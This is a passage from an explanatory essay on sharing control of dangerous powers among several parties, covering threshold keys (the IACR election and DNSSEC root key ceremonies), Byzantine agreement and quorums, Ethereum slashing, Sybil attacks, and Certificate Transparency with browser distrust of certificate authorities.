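| Threshold | Holders needed for abuse | Holders needed to block | Chance of abuse | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single holder would have a 10% chance of each failure, so 3-of-5 is better on both counts. Changing the threshold from there lowers one risk but raises the other, because the number of holders needed for abuse and the number needed for blocking always add up to six. The best threshold depends on how bad each failure would be. With these figures, 4-of-5 does less expected harm than 3-of-5 once abuse is more than 9 times as bad as a stall. Unanimity becomes the best choice only when abuse is more than 729 times as bad, which might be true for releasing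 a dangerous virus but seems very unlikely for signing a cheque.

More holders can reduce both risks together. With nine holders and a threshold of five, abuse and stall each fall to about 0.09%.

Two assumptions make these figures look better than they should. The first is that corrupt holders still cooperate when the others have a proper use for the power. If they refuse, perhaps to extract a concession, the chance of a stall rises from 0.9% to about 5% under 3-of-5, and from 8.1% to about 24% under 4-of-5. The second is that the holders are independent of one another. Thieves have taken several keys at once because the holders shared a weakness, and no choice of k helps much against that.

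### An election that nobody could count

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an election for three directors and four officers. IACR's election page explains that members voted through Helios, an online system that lets voters verify the count cryptographically. Three trustees each held part of the key material for decrypting the result, and the association's rules required all three to take part. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his private key, so the other two could not decrypt the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that the design prevented any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

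The association annulled and reran the election. According to the journalist Graham Turner, it promised clearer written procedures and a 2-of-3 threshold. He also reported that Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee. heise online's *WTF* remarked that these professionals had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

With the one-in-ten chances used above, three trustees who must all act have a 0.1% chance of abuse and a 27% chance of a stall. Under 2-of-3, both chances are 2.8%. There was a case for unanimity, because a vote can be rerun after a stall, while exposed ballots can't be made secret again. But unanimity left the association with no protection against a lost key, which is an ordinary accident and, unlike a trustee's illness, permanent. Under the new threshold, one trustee can lose a key without causing a stall, but two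 trustees can now read people's votes if they collude.

### The key to the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. The "root zone" at the top of its hierarchy directs computers to the operators of endings such as .org and .jp. Extensions called DNSSEC add signatures that let a computer tell a genuine answer from a forged one. Each level's signatures confirm the keys of the level below. The root has no level above it to confirm its keys, so computers that check signatures must already have the public half of its main key, which ICANN (2026) calls the trust anchor.

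The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, manages this key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the ceremonies, usually four a year, at which staff and outside volunteers use the key. At each ceremony, they normally sign the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months.

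IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven volunteers, called crypto officers, to supply their credentials before the device that contains the main key will work. The officers must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, with the affiliate that operates the key or with Verisign, the company that uses the working keys. Each officer keeps the physical key to a safe deposit box, which holds a smart card and is at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from locking up the cards and watching the people who use them.

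The main key is stored whole inside the device, which any three cards can activate. Secret sharing protects the backups instead. If the devices fail, staff can restore the main key from encrypted copies. IANA has divided the key that decrypts these copies among seven recovery share holders, any five of whom can rebuild that key.

Five absent officers would stop a signing, while three absent share holders would stop a recovery. If each person again has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt and a one-in-ten chance of being absent, the 3-of-7 threshold for signing gives a 2.6% chance of abuse and a 0.02% chance of a stall. The 5-of-7 threshold for recovery gives a 0.02% chance of abuse and a 2.6% chance of a stall. The lower threshold suits signing because signing has to happen on time, and anyone misusing the device would have to do so inside a secure site, in front of staff and cameras. Recovery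 is for disasters, so keeping the backups safe matters more than assembling five people quickly.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, would have divided control of the root key more thoroughly by giving shares of it to several separate organisations, each a root key operator. The system in use has one operator, but outsiders must consent and also act as witnesses. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, their duties include telling the wider community whether the ceremony was conducted properly.

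Two events in 2020 tested the arrangement. The first came in February, when a lock failed on a safe that held ceremony equipment. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff had to call off the ceremony planned for the next day. Three days after the planned date, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that they had opened the safe. The failure showed that faulty equipment could delay a ceremony even if every key holder was honest and present.

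The pandemic was a greater danger. ICANN had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion difficult, and now they could not travel. Without new signatures, computers that check DNSSEC would have begun rejecting answers in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four steps, each with a condition for moving to the next:

1. Hold the April ceremony as usual, with at least three officers.
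2. Use only officers living in the United States. The Virginia site had exactly three, so one illness would have ended the plan.
3. Hold a ceremony near Los Angeles without the required officers in the room.
4. Stop signing the root and ask operators everywhere to turn off their checks, with a high risk of widespread failures.

ICANN took the third step on 23 April. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the officers passed the items they held to different ICANN employees and followed the ceremony remotely. Seven people were in the room, and anyone could watch online. They signed nine months of material instead of three so nobody would need to meet again that year.

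Some engineers had objected to this in advance. IANA had raised the possibility of borrowing the officers' keys or drilling open their boxes, and Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, answered that confidence also rested on public observation and an outside audit. These make secret misuse harder, but observers and auditors cannot stop a ceremony by refusing to turn a key, as an officer can. The ceremony could still use three sets of credentials, but they were held by people with the same employer, which the rule about outside officers exists to prevent.

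The episode also showed how much the 3-of-7 threshold depends on ICANN's restraint. ICANN had built the sites so that staff could operate them in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. In slides for an ICANN meeting in early 2020, IANA acknowledged that the conditions for doing so had "not been well defined". The internet's names kept working under a threshold that could be bypassed, while the cryptologists' threshold held and their election failed because they had no way around the missing key. A group that wants an emergency override should decide beforehand who may use it and who will be told, because an override can also be used to abuse the power.

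The holders can sign with a new key, but the signatures are useless until computers elsewhere trust it. This was another check on the holders when the root key changed on 11 October 2026, only the second change since ICANN began signing the root in 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* says the new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before the switch. Computers that update automatically were due to start trusting it after 30 days, which gave outsiders some time to notice a key that should not be there. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went to plan, although ICANN was still looking into reports that some systems had been affected. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

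### Consent and judgment

A threshold controls who may use a power, but it does not ensure that they use it wisely. If three of the five laboratories sincerely believe that a dangerous experiment is safe, they can open the freezer as easily as they could for a sensible vaccine project. Similarly, crypto officers can attest that a ceremony followed its script, but this does not show that the script was a good idea.

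Free riding is a problem here too. Withholding a key takes no effort, but deciding whether to use it means reading the proposal, questioning the applicant and perhaps annoying a colleague. If each laboratory leaves this work to the other four, meeting a 3-of-5 threshold only means that three people approved a proposal nobody had read. Even careful holders can judge only the facts they receive, and an applicant seeking three signatures may tell each laboratory a different story.

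## Reaching one decision when some parties lie

Laboratories that compare notes can catch an applicant who tells each of them a different story. This is harder if one laboratory may also be lying, because it can misreport what the applicant said and give each of the others a different version.

Suppose laboratory A inspects an applicant and tells the others whether to supply him with virus strains. The honest laboratories must all do the same thing, because a refusal by some is useless if another sends the strains. If A is honest, they must also do what A said. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. Computer scientists have since called a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different people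 different lies. They call stating or signing two conflicting things to different audiences equivocation.

### Three laboratories and one liar

Take three laboratories, A, B and C, one of which may be lying. Their messages are unsigned, so nobody can prove what anyone else said. B hears "supply" from A, but C tells B that A said "refuse". B can explain this in two ways:

- A is honest and C is lying. B must then supply, because that was A's report.
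- A told B one thing and C another, and C is passing on its version honestly. B must then do the same as C.

B cannot tell which is true, so it must supply either way, since A may be honest. C heard "refuse" from A, so by the same reasoning it must refuse. So if A is the liar, B sends the strains and C does not. More messages don't help, because a liar can keep telling the same lies.

A fourth laboratory, D, solves the problem. A reports to B, C and D, each of them passes A's report on to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three versions. If A is honest and D lies, B receives "supply" from both A and C, who outvote D. If A lies, B, C and D are all honest and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same majority whatever A told them.

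In general, n parties can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1. Six laboratories, for example, cannot tolerate two liars. If they could, three people could tolerate one liar by each playing the part of two laboratories, since the liar would then control only two of the six. Three people cannot tolerate one liar, so no procedure can work for six laboratories. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, such as when generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

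Tolerating more liars also requires more messages. Four laboratories that allow for one liar need nine messages to agree on A's report. Seven that allow for two liars need 156, because each must also pass on what the others say they heard from one another.

### Signed messages and slow ones

The argument about three laboratories depends on C being able to misquote A. If A signs its report with a signature nobody can forge, C can pass on only what A signed. A can still sign "supply" for B and "refuse" for C, but when B and C exchange the two documents, both have proof that A signed conflicting reports. They then follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as refusing. With signatures, the honest parties can agree on one sender's report no matter how many liars there are.

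Liars who work together can still exploit the timing. If A and D are both lying, D can show B a second signed report from A just before B has to act, too late for B to tell C. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by requiring another signature each time someone passes a report on. With two liars, a report that arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of two parties besides A. Since A is one of the liars, at least one of those two is honest and has already sent the report to everybody.

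If several laboratories have inspected the applicant and disagree, they may have to vote, and the honest ones must then outnumber the liars. With f liars, that takes at least 2f + 1 parties. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already found that this number is enough with digital signatures.

All this assumes that every message arrives within a known time. Suppose instead that the post between B and C may take an unknown number of weeks. A signs "supply" for B and "refuse" for C. B hears nothing from C but cannot wait forever, because C may have closed down. C is in the same position, so both act, and they act differently. The two signed reports will eventually prove A's guilt, but only after the strains have been sent. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) uses a similar argument about three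 groups, in which dishonest parties deal separately with two honest groups that cannot reach each other. When delays have no known limit, the group needs 3f + 1 parties again, with or without signatures.

### Quorums that overlap

A group of n parties that allows for f failures can count on only n − f answers, since the rest may never come. A quorum is a set of parties large enough for its joint decision to bind the whole group. Four laboratories that allow for one liar use quorums of three. Two quorums have six places in total, and there are only four laboratories, so at least two laboratories belong to both. At most one of those is a liar, so at least one honest laboratory takes part in both decisions, and it won't sign two that conflict.

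The panel of five laboratories that decides by three votes lacks this protection, because two groups of three may have only one member in common. If E tells A and B that it votes to cut off the accused, and tells C and D that it votes to clear him, each group counts three votes for its own verdict. Raising the quorum to four prevents this, and if E refuses to answer, the four honest laboratories can still decide.

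| Parties | Liars tolerated | Quorum | Fewest members that two quorums share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

As with shared keys, a higher threshold makes abuse harder but stalling easier. If 100 parties required 80 signatures instead of 67, it would take 60 liars instead of 34 to produce two conflicting decisions. But 21 silent parties could then block every decision, instead of 34.

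Overlapping quorums stop a group from contradicting itself, but they don't guarantee that it ever decides. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that, even if nobody lies, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision when messages can take arbitrarily long and a single party may stop working. At some point the outcome depends on a message from one party, and the others cannot tell whether that party has stopped or its message is late. The proof shows that badly timed delays can always move the group from one undecided state to another.

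The proof rules out a guaranteed decision, but groups can still usually decide quickly. Some protocols get around the problem by having the parties make random choices, so that the probability of never reaching a decision is zero. Others guarantee a decision only once messages start arriving on time. Until then the group may stall, but it does not reach two conflicting decisions.

### Signatures as proof of guilt

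Suppose 100 parties use quorums of 67, and two conflicting decisions each get 67 signatures. That makes 134 signatures from 100 parties, so at least 34 parties signed both. There were too many liars for the quorums to prevent the conflict, but anyone can identify them by comparing the signatures. The same comparison would expose a state that signed two conflicting rules on AI chips, or a record-keeper who showed different records to different people.

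Ethereum, a blockchain, adds a financial penalty to this proof. Validators, the participants that vote on what goes into its ledger, each deposit a stake of at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. A version of the ledger becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) sets out two voting rules and proves that two conflicting versions can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake break one of them. A validator must not cast two different votes for the same point in the ledger. Each vote also covers a span between two points, and a validator must not cast a vote whose span encloses the span of another of its votes. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) proves that a validator that follows the protocol never breaks such rules by accident.

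The two offending votes are enough evidence on their own. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes an earlier design in which any validator could submit them and collect 4% of the offender's deposit. In the present system, according to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, the reward goes to the validator that adds the evidence to the ledger, because that validator could easily steal a report from whoever found it. Searching for offences is therefore unpaid work that benefits everybody. Only one volunteer is needed, and so far there seem to be enough.

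Ethereum's penalty, known as slashing, has two main parts. The first is 1/4096 of the balance, or half an ETH for a validator with the maximum of 2,048 ETH, according to *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* by Chorus One, a company that runs validators. The second comes 18 days later and depends on the share of all stake slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. The offender loses three times that share of its balance, which is about 3% if validators with 1% of all stake were caught, and everything if the share reaches a third. An attack large enough to produce two final ledgers therefore costs the attackers their whole deposits, while a lone mistake costs little.

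The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026) gives the total stake as 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, nearly 36% of all ETH. The attackers would have lost a third of that, 14.6 million ETH, which was worth about $30 billion at the 10 November price of $2,069.95 given in EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026). COINTURK's *Ethereum Foundation bağlantılı cüzdan 2.500 ETH daha sattı* (2026) reports that the price fell below $1,700 ten days later. That cut the penalty to less than $25 billion. The deterrent thus depends on the market price of ETH, which a successful attack might drive down.

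Without slashing, an attack could cost far less, because attackers who could sell their stake afterwards would mainly bear the cost of tying up the money during the attack. Validators earned an average of 2.63% a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Block. At that rate, tying up 14.6 million ETH for a week costs about 7,400 ETH, roughly a two-thousandth of what attackers would lose to slashing.

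Slashing has so far punished carelessness in almost every case. Consensys, a company that runs validators, counted 414 slashed validators by February 2024 and knew of no deliberate misconduct among them. In September 2025, Unlock Blockchain put the total at fewer than 500 out of 1.2 million. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes the slashing of a cluster of 39 validators that month to errors in handling keys. According to eth2book.info, slashing typically happens because an operator runs the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep a backup, and the machines sign different votes. It mentions one exception, an attack on an intermediary that supplies validators with blocks. The penalties may have deterred larger attacks, but these cases cannot show whether they did.

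### The limits of forfeitable deposits

A targeted penalty hurts only the attackers. If an attack instead makes the currency collapse, honest holders suffer as much as the attackers do. Budish and colleagues ask when a protocol can guarantee a targeted penalty, and they prove three results.

Such a guarantee is impossible if attackers may hold half the stake or more and honest validators may sometimes be offline, even when messages arrive promptly. Suppose half the validators secretly keep their own ledger, as though they had never heard from the other half, and publish it later. A newcomer then sees two ledgers. Either could have come from honest validators while the other half was offline, so the newcomer cannot tell which half to punish.

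When message delays have no known limit, attackers need only a third of the stake. They can send conflicting messages to two honest groups, as A did to B and C, and sell their stake before the groups compare what they heard.

A targeted penalty is possible if all honest validators stay active, delays have a known limit and the attackers have less than two-thirds of the stake. Under these conditions, a protocol by Budish and colleagues produces proof of guilt, delivers it to every honest validator before the attackers can withdraw their deposits, and gets the honest validators to agree on the penalty. It uses three rounds of voting instead of the usual two, because with two the proof may not spread in time. The limit on delays can be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact one another outside the network. This result is a good reason for Ethereum to make validators wait before they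 can withdraw.

No protocol can raise the limit above two-thirds if it must also keep working when attackers have just under a third of the stake. Large groups of attackers are hard to punish because validators carry out their own automatic penalties, whereas an ordinary lender can turn to a court (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026, *Too Late to Slash*).

People outside the protocol may then have to step in. On Solana, another blockchain, penalties would work this way in any case. Helius says honest participants would have to coordinate outside the network, restart it and remove the offender's stake. They had never done so when Helius wrote.

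### Who counts as a party

The calculations above assume that each party has one vote. In a group that anyone can join under any name, a liar can gain extra votes by joining many times. Three honest laboratories can tolerate one liar as a fourth member, but not if the liar registers seven times. The computer scientist John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are nearly always possible under realistic conditions.

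Open systems therefore allocate votes by a scarce resource instead of giving each name one vote. Bitcoin uses computing power, and Ethereum uses stake. Ten validators with 32 ETH each have the same voting weight as one with 320 ETH, so splitting a deposit adds no votes. The drawback is that richer participants get more votes.

The number of validators is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent parties. In October 2026, after thieves diverted some of its rewards, MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators with more than 523,000 ETH, according to Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*. One operator ran all of them. One company, Bitmine, had staked 5.07 million ETH by late September, nearly 12% of the total, according to figures from The Block. Three companies of that size could together exceed the one-third limit. Validators with separate owners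 may also run the same software, and a fault shared by 34 of 100 equal validators can do as much damage as 34 validators that lie.

A closed group can keep out false identities by checking who its members are, but somebody then has to decide whom to admit. Laboratories and governments could also carry out a version of the Sybil attack. A company could enter several subsidiaries as separate members, and a powerful state could bring in allies that always vote with it.

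Stellar, a payment network, uses a protocol that David Mazières described in 2015. Each participant chooses sets of others whose agreement it considers sufficient. A quorum is a group that contains at least one such set for each of its members. Stellar has no single membership list, and participants can't buy votes with an entry deposit. Fake participants have no influence over anyone who doesn't choose to rely on them.

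The choices must fit together, however. Suppose A, B and C rely only on one another, and so do D, E and F. Each trio is a quorum, and the two have no members in common, so they can reach opposite decisions even if nobody lies. If D, E and F also require agreement from A and B, this can't happen. Any quorum that includes D must then include A and B, and since A relies on C, it must include C too. But now A, B and C can each stop all six, although nobody appointed them to run the network. In 2019, Minjeong Kim, Yujin Kwon and Yongdae Kim found a similar concentration in Stellar. As participants had then set up their choices, the failure of two nodes, both run by the Stellar foundation, would have stopped the whole network.

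### Laboratories, companies and governments

The five laboratories could adopt much of this without special software. They could number their decisions, sign one answer to each, and exchange the signed answers before acting. They could also raise their panel's quorum from three to four. If the panel then reached two conflicting verdicts, the signatures would show who had voted for both.

These methods would help them agree on one decision, but it might be the wrong one. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty device supplies meaningless data, their methods only ensure that every processor uses the same data. Similarly, if an applicant fools laboratory A, the others will all act on A's mistaken report. Several independent inspections would help, and Lamport and colleagues recommend using several radars in a missile defence system for the same reason.

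They also argue that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither choice could then be called bad. This is less reassuring when the vote is on whether to run a dangerous experiment, because experts may be evenly divided due to poor evidence, and one of the choices could still be disastrous.

Automatic penalties need breaches that a machine can verify. A computer can check whether two signatures conflict, but not whether an experiment makes a virus more dangerous, and even honest experts may disagree about that. It is also hard to tell why a party has stayed silent. Budish and colleagues focus on conflicting decisions partly because these prove misconduct, while network problems may have caused a failure to decide. Ethereum also fines validators that seem inactive, whatever the reason. A treaty that did the same would punish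 governments for power cuts, but a government that wanted to avoid an inspection would probably delay the inspectors' visas rather than sign two contradictory statements.

People also sometimes contradict themselves for good reasons. An official who approves a shipment on Monday and withdraws her approval on Wednesday may have seen new test results. The laboratories could allow for this by requiring that every new answer cite the one it replaces and be sent to all members. Only a hidden change of mind would then count as equivocation.

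A slashed validator gets no hearing, which may be tolerable when an isolated mistake costs it a tiny part of its deposit. Expelling a laboratory over a clerical error would be much harsher. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) propose using rules built into the technology to govern AI systems that no identifiable person can control. They argue that such rules must be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and must not let anyone dominate others. The laboratories could meet part of this demand by using signatures to establish who equivocated and having a panel hear the accused before it decides the penalty.

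The panel can only hear a case that somebody brings to it. To prove that a party lied, one person needs both of the conflicting messages it signed, and a careful liar will send them to people who have no reason to talk to each other.

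## Public records and exclusion as the penalty

A public record makes this kind of lying much harder. If nobody acts on a statement until it appears in a public list, a liar can't show it to one person and hide it from the rest. The web has such lists for certificates, the files that let a browser check whether it has reached the real site. Browser makers can also penalise an organisation that breaks the rules, without courts or police, by no longer accepting its certificates.

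### Who vouches for a website

When someone opens their bank's website in a café, the browser has to distinguish the bank's server from an impostor on the café's network. The server sends a certificate, which ties a public key to a name such as bank.example. An organisation called a certificate authority has signed the certificate after checking that whoever requested it controls that name. Each browser relies on a list of authorities that its maker has approved, called a root store, and shows a warning if the certificate doesn't trace back to one of them.

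Any authority on the list can vouch for any name, so the power to vouch has a 1-of-n threshold. Suppose there are 100 authorities, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 63%, and one failure is enough to let an impostor pose as any site on the web. A bank gains little by choosing its own authority carefully, because the impostor can go to a worse one.

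This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that began as a collaboration of notaries. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security firm.

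DigiNotar kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), and acknowledged it only after someone in Iran wrote on a forum that a warning about a DigiNotar certificate had appeared when they tried to log in to Gmail. The Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, a protection that very few other sites had. DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com. Whoever held it could intercept traffic between Iranian users and Google and read their mail and passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though this only roughly indicates the number of people affected.

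They also identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, along with their activity records, and had deleted or altered some entries. A rogue certificate could also carry the same serial number as a genuine one. Nobody could safely rely on any DigiNotar certificate, so browser makers stopped accepting any of them. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that the attack led to DigiNotar's bankruptcy. The attack also harmed the Dutch government, whose online services relied on DigiNotar, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes.

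### Certificate Transparency

The only full record of what DigiNotar had signed was on DigiNotar's own servers. Certificate Transparency puts that record in public. It uses transparency logs, which are records that can only be added to and whose keeper can be caught altering them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify an experimental second version of the system, which keeps the main steps of the first:

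1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs. Each log accepts only drafts that lead back to an authority on its own list, which keeps out floods of junk.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp. This is a receipt, and it commits the operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time. The authority usually puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
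3. The operator adds the entry to the log and signs a new summary of everything in it.
4. The browser checks the receipts when it connects to the site. Many browsers require receipts from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).
5. Monitors download every new entry and search for names they care about. Anyone can run one.

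A receipt doesn't mean that anybody has checked whether the authority was right to issue the certificate, and the log's operator publishes rogue certificates as well as genuine ones. The bank, or a monitoring service working for it, has to notice that somebody else has obtained a certificate in the bank's name. If the operator has promised to publish within 24 hours, an impostor may have up to 48 hours before the entry can be inspected, because the operator may also serve a summary that is a day old.

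### Proving what is in the log

The signed summary comes from a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function to reduce a long list to one short number. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that give the same number.

Take a log with seven certificates, numbered 0 to 6. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one number, the root, is left. Write h3 for the hash of certificate 3, and h23 for the hash of h2 and h3 together. The last step combines h0123 with h456 to give the root, which the operator signs. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator needs to supply only three numbers:

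| The checker has | The operator supplies | The checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate 3 | Nothing | h3 |
| h3 | h2 | h23 |
| h23 | h01 | h0123 |
| h0123 | h456 | The root |

If the result matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find numbers that produce the same root, which the hash function makes practically impossible.

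Doubling the size of the log adds one number to the proof. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 numbers, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, whereas a billion one-kilobyte certificates would fill a terabyte.

A similar proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h0123, when the log contained four certificates. When the log has seven, the operator sends her h456, which she combines with h0123. The result should match the new root, but it won't if the operator has deleted or changed any of the first four certificates. For a billion entries, this proof never needs more than 31 numbers.

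### A log with two faces

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one for the public that leaves out a rogue certificate and one for the intended victim that includes it. Each tree would pass both kinds of check. Signed roots for two different trees of the same size prove the fraud, but as with the laboratories' conflicting reports, somebody has to obtain both and compare them.

Computer scientists call this exchange of roots "gossip". Laurie and colleagues leave its design to others and acknowledge that, without it, users have to trust each log. A browser also cannot easily request a proof for every site the user visits, because each request would reveal the site to the log's operator.

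Requiring two receipts reduces the danger. Suppose there are ten independent log operators, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.4%. An attacker needs two corrupt operators and a bad authority among the hundred to obtain a rogue certificate and keep it out of public view. The chance that all of these exist is about 0.3%, compared with 63% for the bad authority alone. The logs don't make a bad authority less likely, so most of their value depends on somebody reading them.

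Google (2026) describes a planned successor that would build the tree into the certificates. An authority would sign one summary covering many certificates, and each site would send a short proof that its certificate was among them. The main purpose is to save space, since signatures that can withstand quantum computers are long. The design would also make recording a certificate part of issuing it, so an authority could no longer skip that step.

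### Who reads the record

In September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the American company Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days after Thawte had issued it. In DigiNotar's case, seven weeks had passed between the first rogue certificate and the public exposure of the one for google.com.

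Unauthorized certificates from Fina, a Croatian authority, went unnoticed for much longer. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up website names. It later explained that they were for internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, where Cloudflare should have found them, since it operates logs itself and runs a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. But Cloudflare admitted that its system sent no alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

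Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before Zhang (2025) described the certificates in *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list. Three were still valid. Microsoft blocked them within a day, and Fina then revoked them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates and called the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up names don't require receipts from the logs, so the certificates would still have worked if Fina hadn't logged them.

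A site owner, like the farmer waiting at the canal gate, monitors the log for his own benefit, which should prevent free riding. The Fina case suggests that self-interest isn't enough when checking is tedious and trouble is rare. Because the logs are public, strangers like Zhang can check them without permission and may catch what the owner misses.

The work of enforcement is divided as follows:

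| Task | Who does it for web certificates |
|---|---|
| Making the rule | Authorities and browser makers agree on minimum standards in a body called the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers add policies of their own |
| Detecting a breach | Log operators keep the evidence, and site owners, researchers and monitoring services search it |
| Judging it | Each browser maker decides, often after a public discussion in which the authority can answer |
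| Acting on it | The authority revokes the bad certificate, and browser makers can drop the authority |

### Dropping an authority

A browser maker can drop a certificate authority by changing the browser's list of trusted authorities in a software update. Anyone who then visits a site with one of the rejected certificates sees a full-page warning. Sites don't want to lose visitors, so they buy certificates from another authority. Dropping the authority punishes it by taking away its business, and also prevents further abuse because the browser no longer accepts its signature. A boycott of a wool merchant lacks this preventive effect, because he can still cheat strangers.

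The harm also falls on sites that did nothing wrong. With DigiNotar, browser makers had little choice, since any certificate might have been false. In later cases Google gave sites time to move:

| Authority | Google's grounds | New certificates | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, plan agreed in July 2017 | It broke industry rules and let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight | Rejected if issued from its old system after 1 December 2017 | Rejected in two stages, in April and October 2018 |
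| Entrust, announced on 27 June 2024 | Six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve | Rejected if issued after 11 November 2024 | Accepted until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, announced on 30 May 2025 | Compliance failures, broken promises and no measurable progress | Rejected if issued after 31 July 2025 | Accepted until they expired |

The Symantec case began in January 2017, when a post on a Mozilla forum drew attention to suspicious certificates. Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte, so a sudden ban would have affected many sites. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a transition in which another company would issue certificates for Symantec while it rebuilt its own system. Symantec chose DigiCert, then decided to sell it the business instead of rebuilding. Chromium's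 *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that Chrome first rejected certificates issued before June 2016, which it considered the riskiest, and then all those from the old system.

The logs made gentler treatment possible in the later cases. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the cut-off for Entrust depends on the date of a certificate's earliest log receipt. Entrust could backdate a certificate but could not forge the log operator's signed timestamp, so Google could spare existing sites without letting Entrust evade the cut-off. An organisation that used Entrust inside its own network could also set its computers to keep accepting the certificates.

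Google's 2025 notice, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, applied these terms to Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary. The two companies had about nine weeks between the announcement and the cut-off, while Entrust had four and a half months. The last of Symantec's old certificates worked for 15 months after the July 2017 plan.

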